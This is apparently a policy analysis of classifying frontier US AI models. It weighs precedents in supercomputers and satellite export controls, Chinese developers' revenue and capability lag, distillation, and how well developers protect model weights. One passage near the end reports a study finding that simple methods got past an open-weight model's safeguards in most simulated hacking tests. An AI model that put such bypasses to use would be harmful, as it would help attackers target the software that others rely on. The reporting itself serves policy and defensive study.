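Cray Computer, which Seymour Cray had founded after leaving Cray Research, closed in March 1995 (*Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11*, 1995). Cray Research accepted a takeover by Silicon Graphics in early 1996 (*Cray Research, Inc*). Cray's share of the computing power on a public list of the world's 500 fastest machines fell from about a third in 1993 to 2% by 2004. The list omits some secret machines, so it may understate what Cray sold to intelligence agencies.

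The government still got faster computers. The National Academies' *The Role of Government in Supercomputing* cites an industry estimate that the American market for the most powerful machines had been worth about $1 billion a year since 1994. The government spent $700 million to $800 million of that each year, and its spending had barely changed in ten years. Over roughly the same period, the average speed of the machines on the public list rose tenfold every four years, or about 300-fold in a decade. In the early 2000s, no private industrial user had one of the 20 fastest machines.

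Public money supported the market for the fastest computers, but commercial customers had paid to develop many of the processors. By June 2004, more than 60% of the 500 fastest machines, including 12 of the top 20, used only standard commercial processors and connections. American companies made 17 of the top 20 in both 1993 and 2003, although a Japanese machine was the fastest from 2002 to mid-2004.

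This is the most encouraging of the three cases for government-funded AI, because a developer of classified models could also use commercial chips. But if an order ended every American developer's commercial sales, chipmakers would lose many of the customers who now pay for better chips.

A steady budget would also achieve less than it did with supercomputers. Berg and Ho assumed that a dollar buys 30% more AI computing power each year. At that rate, a fixed yearly budget for new chips would buy 2.2 times as much computing power after three years. A developer that quadrupled its spending each year would by then be spending 64 times as much. The starting cost is also higher. The government's entire yearly spending on supercomputers in the 1990s would pay for about a week of Anthropic's compute at the autumn 2026 rate, or perhaps two weeks after adjusting for inflation.

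Each laboratory had to buy its own supercomputer, but government agencies could all share one classified AI model. The government would still have to pay the full cost of training, which Anthropic now spreads across its commercial customers.

The government could also switch from Cray to cheaper machines because American companies were free to develop and sell them. If only frontier models were classified, the government would probably also classify any American model that outperformed one of them. Only foreign developers could then sell a better model commercially.

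### Communications satellites under weapons controls

Communications satellites had a large commercial market before Congress tightened the rules on exporting them. In 1996, the government had moved them from the State Department's weapons export rules (ITAR) to the Commerce Department's looser ones. A congressional inquiry later found that engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had helped China investigate a failed rocket launch without the required licence. Lawmakers worried that this help could improve Chinese missiles, and Congress put satellites back under ITAR from March 1999.

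The rules did not ban exports to most countries. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study with the Commerce Department, found that officials denied fewer than 1% of licence applications between 2003 and 2006. But agreements to give foreign customers technical help took more than three months on average to approve. The French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002. A year later, the satellite operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium instead of its usual American supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared the export rules, according to The Space Review.

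Estimates of how much market share American companies lost vary widely. The largest is from *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*, by the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group. Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) gives figures from CSIS, a think tank, and Flight International gives the satellite industry's figures for 2000. The Air Force study measured the share in three ways.

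| Source and measure | US share before the 1999 change | US share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AIA, commercial satellites | 73% | 27% |
| CSIS, commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% | 50% |
| Flight International, communications satellites | 75% | 45% |
| Air Force study, manufacturing revenue | 63% | 42% |
| Air Force study, all commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 65% |
| Air Force study, geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% | 62% |

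The last row is probably the fairest comparison because it covers only geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. It leaves out the large groups of small satellites that American companies launched in the late 1990s for new telephone networks such as Iridium. Those launches temporarily raised the American share. The American share of geostationary satellites fell by only ten percentage points.

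The controls may not have caused even that fall. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) points out that manufacturers record revenue when a satellite is launched, often at least three years after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 therefore came from satellites ordered under the earlier weapons controls. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s also hurt American companies. The State Department blamed foreign competition and technical faults as well as regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. CSIS's *Preserving America’s Strength in Satellite Technology* adds that foreign governments were subsidising their own manufacturers.

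The American share also recovered while satellites were still under the weapons rules. Hoffner found that it was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached a record 69% in 2013, though he acknowledges that it might have been higher without the rules. In Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), William Reinsch, who led a trade group, had called the lost share "permanently lost".

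Companies that answered the Air Force study's survey reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of the rules. That was 17% of their foreign sales but little more than 1% of their total sales. SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA* reports that the trade group estimated losses of $20.8 billion for 1999 to 2009, more than three times as much per year. Both figures come from companies that wanted looser rules, but the lower one is at least a sum of losses that individual companies reported.

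About 100 of the 3,780 organisations surveyed for *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said that export controls had also changed their research spending. One asked, "why develop products with limited customers?" An AI developer's investors might have the same objection to funding a classified model.

Most American space companies remained healthy because they depended little on exports. Foreign customers provided about 6% to 10% of their sales between 2003 and 2006, while total sales grew by 44%. American defence customers accounted for 39% of sales in 2003 and 35% in 2006, and other American customers bought most of the rest. The experience of satellite makers is therefore better evidence about restrictions on foreign access, such as the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, than about classification, which would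 also end a developer's sales to American commercial customers. Customers of that kind bought more than half of what space companies sold by 2006.

AI customers can also leave much faster. A satellite operator makes a few large orders and waits years for delivery, while most of Anthropic's customers can switch within weeks. Satellite makers had about a decade to win back their share, and they kept selling and improving their products throughout. Without sales, Anthropic would have about 19 months at fourfold growth.

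Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's rules in November 2014, more than 15 years after Congress had tightened restrictions on them. Officials could not make the change until Congress passed another law, and sales to China remained illegal. Hoffner notes that the government loosened the rules in both 1996 and 2014, when public spending on space was falling and commercial demand was growing. If Congress classified AI models and later wanted to spend less on them, it might let developers start selling them again.

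## Who would lead if the best American models were classified

If the United States classified all its frontier models and ended their developers' commercial sales, the best model available to ordinary customers would be Chinese. In early December 2026, that would have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was about three months behind the best American model on sale. The most capable model in existence would probably still be American for at least another year, because Anthropic and OpenAI could keep training in secret while their savings lasted. If the order covered only one developer, an American rival could take the lead with its next release.

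The worry that classification would pass the frontier to a less secure developer assumes that the restricted developer's budget falls, its customers leave, and their money pays for more training elsewhere. It also assumes that a rival then reaches the frontier and protects its models less well. The later steps are less certain than the first. A full cut-off would certainly shrink the budget eventually, though Anthropic's cash would last about 19 months at its usual rate of growth.

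### Where the customers would go

If an order covered only Anthropic, most of its customers would probably move to another American developer. If OpenAI won half of the $68 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by the autumn, its revenue would rise from about $50 billion a year to $84 billion. But OpenAI would not need that money to catch up, because the two companies are rarely more than a few months apart and OpenAI had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025.

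Other American companies could compete. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, about half of Anthropic's total. Meta owned about 2.3 million, though it used many of them to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. xAI has since rented Anthropic a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If Anthropic gave up the data centre after losing its customers, xAI could use it for its own models.

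A rule that covered every American developer would leave customers with Chinese models, a few European ones and any older American models the rule allowed. Many customers already use Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, Chinese models handled about 18 trillion tokens a week by June 2026, against about 5.5 trillion for American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that OpenRouter's figures can mislead, because most people who use Claude probably don't go through it. But Fortune (2026) reported in July that startups and some of the largest American companies were adopting Chinese models.

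The main attraction of Chinese open-weight models is their price. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong calls flagship models "too expensive", and Mozilla's chief technology officer says that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. A company that does not want to send its data to China can run an open-weight model on its own servers.

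Most customers who still pay Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to pay more for better models. If they could no longer buy them, some would give up on their hardest tasks instead of moving them to a weaker model.

### How much Chinese developers would earn

Chinese developers earn little from all this use. An October 2026 study found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The table shows the study's run-rate revenue figures, as 张 reports them in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

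| Developer | Run-rate revenue, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 |
| ByteDance | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access, so they leave out some of those companies' AI income. DeepSeek's revenue is particularly uncertain. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives an estimate of only $500 million from Rhodium Group, an American research firm.

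One reason for the low revenue is that anyone can sell access to an open-weight model, including companies that paid nothing to train it. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, on August 26, and other companies were selling access to it within hours. By September 15, according to 张, Z.ai had 26 competitors, eight of which charged less than it did. Its share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Outside companies handled about 75% of the OpenRouter use of an older Z.ai model, GLM-5, on one day that month, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

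These shares limit how much money a ban on American sales could send to China. You and Bye put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August. If half of that work moved to Chinese open-weight models at 30% of the price, customers would spend about $16 billion a year on them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports roughly that relative price for an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5. If the Chinese developers kept between 8% and 25% of the spending, they would gain $1.3 billion to $3.9 billion a year, on top of the $11 billion they earn now. Most of the rest would go to companies that host the models. Some of these hosts would be American cloud companies, which could use chips that had been serving Claude and ChatGPT.

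Chinese developers could try to keep more of the money. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K3, requires larger hosting companies to sign a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from the model. The licence may be hard to enforce, because courts have not settled who, if anyone, holds copyright in a model's weights.

A more reliable way is to stop publishing the weights of new models, though Chinese developers would then have secret weights to protect again. Alibaba was already moving in that direction in the spring of 2026. If the same customers still came, Chinese developers could collect the whole $16 billion and more than double their revenue.

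### Investors, the state and chips

Chinese developers depend more on investors than on customers. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). That was about 20 times what they raised in all of 2025, but about a seventh of what Anthropic raised in its two share sales of 2026.

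Investors value these companies highly relative to their revenue. Rhodium put Moonshot's valuation at about 50 times its yearly revenue and DeepSeek's at 163 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. At its reported valuation of $74 billion, DeepSeek could raise $5.9 billion by selling 8% of its shares. That is about 12 times its yearly revenue on Rhodium's estimate, but it would pay for less than eight weeks of Anthropic's computing at the autumn rate. Classification would remove DeepSeek's strongest competitors from the market, which could raise its valuation further. But investors can leave quickly. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, a listed Chinese rival lost 40% of its market value in two days, according to Fortune.

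The large Chinese internet companies have more money, but they are also spending it fast. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* expects Chinese investment in AI infrastructure to double to $139 billion in 2026 and reach $193 billion in 2027. It puts American data-centre investment at about $800 billion in 2026. In the first half of the year, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than their businesses brought in. State funds supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, and Rhodium expects the government to keep favouring chipmakers over model developers. Beijing might change those priorities if it believed the United States was building secret models for its military.

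Chip supply may limit Chinese developers more than money does. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies are working around the shortage. The food-delivery company Meituan says it used only Chinese-made chips to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which performed about as well as American models released five months earlier. Other companies buy Nvidia chips when the US government allows it or rent them in third countries.

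A full cut-off could make chips easier to rent by freeing the American ones that now serve customers. The government would have to stop Chinese developers from renting these chips, including through companies in other countries.

### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the day when a closed model on public sale first reached its score on a combined set of tests. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score, 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

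Other measures mostly give longer gaps. From January to May 2026, the gap averaged four months on Epoch AI's general index, and Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Gaps in hacking ability matter more here because they could determine which models the government classified. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives the results of a similar comparison that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made in the summer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

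| Ability | Source | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 |
| General, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Long tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 |
| Hacking, summer 2026 | AISI | 4–7 |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 |
| Visual reasoning | Epoch AI | 7 |

The true gaps are probably larger. Developers can tune a model to score highly on well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. These comparisons also leave out models that American developers have built but not released. However, AISI found that the gap in hacking, which had been between six and ten months, had shrunk.

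The figures are also backward-looking. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level can differ from how long the follower will need to catch up. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi. The best score among models on sale had risen by about 45 points in the previous 177 days. At that pace, Moonshot would need about four months to reach 368.

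This matters most if the cut-off applies only to frontier models. Raschka found that leading open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by two to six months. If American developers could sell only their existing models, a Chinese model might therefore match the best of them within about half a year, then surpass them and win customers on quality as well as price.

### How long overtaking would take

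To overtake a classified model, a rival must progress faster than its developer does. Suppose the developer starts L months ahead. Let s be its speed after the order and r the rival's speed, both as a share of the frontier's earlier pace. The lead shrinks by r − s months every month, so the rival draws level after:

T = L ÷ (r − s)

The table gives the result in months for two starting leads.

| Classified developer's speed | Rival's speed | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
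|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Full | 3 | 7 |
| Half | Full | 6 | 14 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 12 | 28 |
| Half | Half | Never | Never |

A classified developer could use its savings to continue research at the same pace for a time after the order. If OpenAI did so for the nine months its savings might last and then stopped research completely, a Chinese follower would catch up 12 to 16 months after the order. Under the same assumptions, catching up with Anthropic, which has 19 months of savings, would take 22 to 26 months. Either company would probably cut spending before its money ran out, so its lead would start to shrink earlier but might last longer.

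These dates assume that the rival continues at full speed. Whether it could do so depends on how much its progress relies on seeing and using American models.

### What followers gain from the leaders

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Those two companies are only months behind, which suggests that they can manage with much less compute, partly by copying what has already worked.

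Other teams can copy an AI advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 matched it within months and, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, used about a tenth of o1's training compute. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, but other developers now knew the approach worked.

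Copying should also save a follower some experiments. MiniMax's spending fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. A follower that learned exactly how a new model worked would still have to train its own, which might take three months, while the leader continued to improve.

Distillation can save more. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 34% on the science test. Distillation thus passes on some abilities better than others, and it works less well when the new model is very small.

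From this and similar evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Chinese developers may already rely on it. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and said that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges. These exchanges could have supplied about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as it took to distil R1. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has reason to stress the threat, but the number of exchanges at least suggests that MiniMax found Claude's answers valuable.

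A rough calculation shows how much followers might lose without distillation. If a leader's compute grows fourfold a year and better methods triple what each unit of compute achieves, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A follower that saves a factor k in compute then gains:

time gained = ln k ÷ ln 12 years

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be ln 10 ÷ ln 12 years behind, or about 11 months. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three to five, it gains five to eight months and is only three to six months behind. That is close to the measured gaps, though the match may be partly luck, since the tripling is an assumption and followers have clever methods of their own. If the calculation is roughly right, followers that lost access to American models would gradually fall back to about 11 months behind.

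### How classification could widen the gap

Classification would stop outsiders from distilling a new model, because they could no longer buy its answers. Epoch AI makes a similar point about developers that reserve their strongest models for themselves or chosen customers. But followers would keep everything they had already collected. In a frontier-only cut-off, they could still use the older American models, though they would gain less as those models aged. In a single-company cut-off, they could use models from that company's American rivals, so they would lose very little.

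Secrecy would also slow the spread of methods. American developers and their rivals now learn from each other as researchers publish, gossip and change jobs. Researchers on a classified project could still read what the rest of the world published, including the details of Chinese open-weight models, while their rivals would learn almost nothing from them. The government might even conceal that a new approach had worked, so that nobody else would know to try it.

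The o1 case suggests that secrecy can do little to delay rivals who know the result. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a recurring cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance and open developers then work out how to copy it. Even if a method stayed secret, followers could discover it independently. Classification could also drive away researchers who could not get a security clearance, and some would take what they knew to a rival, perhaps in China.

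A classified developer could move the chips that served customers to research and use its best model to speed up its own work, a gain that should grow as models improve. If Congress also paid for enough compute, the developer might pull further ahead, and followers would be unable to learn from it.

So the rival's speed in the formula might well fall, but the classified developer's speed would depend on public money. A Chinese follower slowed to three-quarters of its earlier pace would never overtake a fully funded American project, but it would overtake one that ran out of money and stopped.

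### How well developers protect their models

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by a RAND team led by Sella Nevo, defines five levels of security according to the strongest attackers that a developer could probably stop. It gives an example team, length of time and budget for each kind of attack.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical resources of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
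| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable spy agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND concluded that no company could yet reach level five, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. A developer at that level would keep weights on isolated computers and give very few people access to them. This is much easier without millions of customers, whose requests require copies of the model in many data centres. Classification should therefore make the restricted developer's own models considerably safer from theft, if the developer can afford the changes.

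RAND did not grade individual companies, so comparisons rely mostly on developers' promises and publicly known breaches. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced protections meant to stop most criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically targeted it, so its target was close to level three. xAI said the same year that its security could stop a motivated attacker who lacked government backing. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends level two for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, level three for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and level four for those that could automate it.

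These are goals, and past breaches are less reassuring. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and read staff discussions about the company's technology. A single insider can also do a lot of damage. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. He had copied files on Google's chips and data centres to a personal account.

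Less is known about Chinese developers. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. An amateur could have found it, so DeepSeek's security for that database did not meet even level one. The company closed it quickly, and a lapse from early 2025 is weak evidence about its current security or that of other Chinese developers.

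In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an early version of one of the French company's models. Mistral lets business customers run some of its closed models on their own computers, which gives it less control over the weights. Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to protect the weights of their most capable models against outside attackers and insiders.

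Models would probably be easier to steal from any leading commercial developer than from a well-run classified project. There is too little evidence to say that OpenAI or Google protects its models less well than Anthropic does, so cutting off a single company might shift the lead to a developer with much the same security. American security plans focus mainly on theft by China, but if a Chinese developer took the lead, the Chinese government could demand the model instead of stealing it.

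### Models with no weights left to steal

RAND's security levels stop being useful once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download them instead of stealing them. For the same reason, the European code exempts a model from its security rules if a more capable one is available for download.

The danger then comes from misuse. GLM-5.3 can write working attacks on software by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The work was done for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the government's testers also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. A developer can't withdraw published weights or stop people from removing a model's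 safeguards, so AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

AISI adds that a gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Before GLM-5.3 came out, organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Classification could waste some of this time. If only government staff and contractors could use the best American models, hospitals and banks would have to wait for someone with clearance to find the flaws in their software, while open-weight models continued to improve. A classification order would have to let officials share what they found, even if they couldn't share the model.

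### How many developers and countries the rule covers

An order that covered one American developer would protect only its lead over the next developer. If that lead was three months, a foreign spy agency could steal the rival's slightly weaker model instead. Customers would also move their spending to the rival, so the unprotected model would soon be the better one unless the government paid for the classified project to keep up. The worry about weaker security applies most to this case, which would also do the least to widen the gap between the United States and China.

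A rule covering all American developers would protect a larger lead, perhaps three to seven months at first, and more if losing access to American models slowed followers down. Its main drawback is that it would push customers worldwide towards Chinese models and the companies that host them. Lawmakers would also have to cover American open-weight models such as Ergo. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews have not included open models so far. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on such models in summer 2026 and decided against it. Even with a ban, foreigners could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded.

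If allied countries adopted the rule too, Mistral and other allied developers could not take over the customers that American companies lost. This would matter little at the frontier, where scaling01 notes that Europe has shown no serious interest in competing. Allies could help more by stopping Chinese developers from renting chips in their data centres. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also make much of the equipment, chips and memory needed for AI, so together with the United States they could slow China's supply of computing power.

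Allied governments could also buy the classified models. NATO's other members spend roughly $600 billion a year on defence. If they paid American developers 2% of that, the $12 billion a year would cover less than a third of Anthropic's autumn compute bill. In return, they would expect access for their own cleared staff, and each country with access would give spies more people and computers to target.
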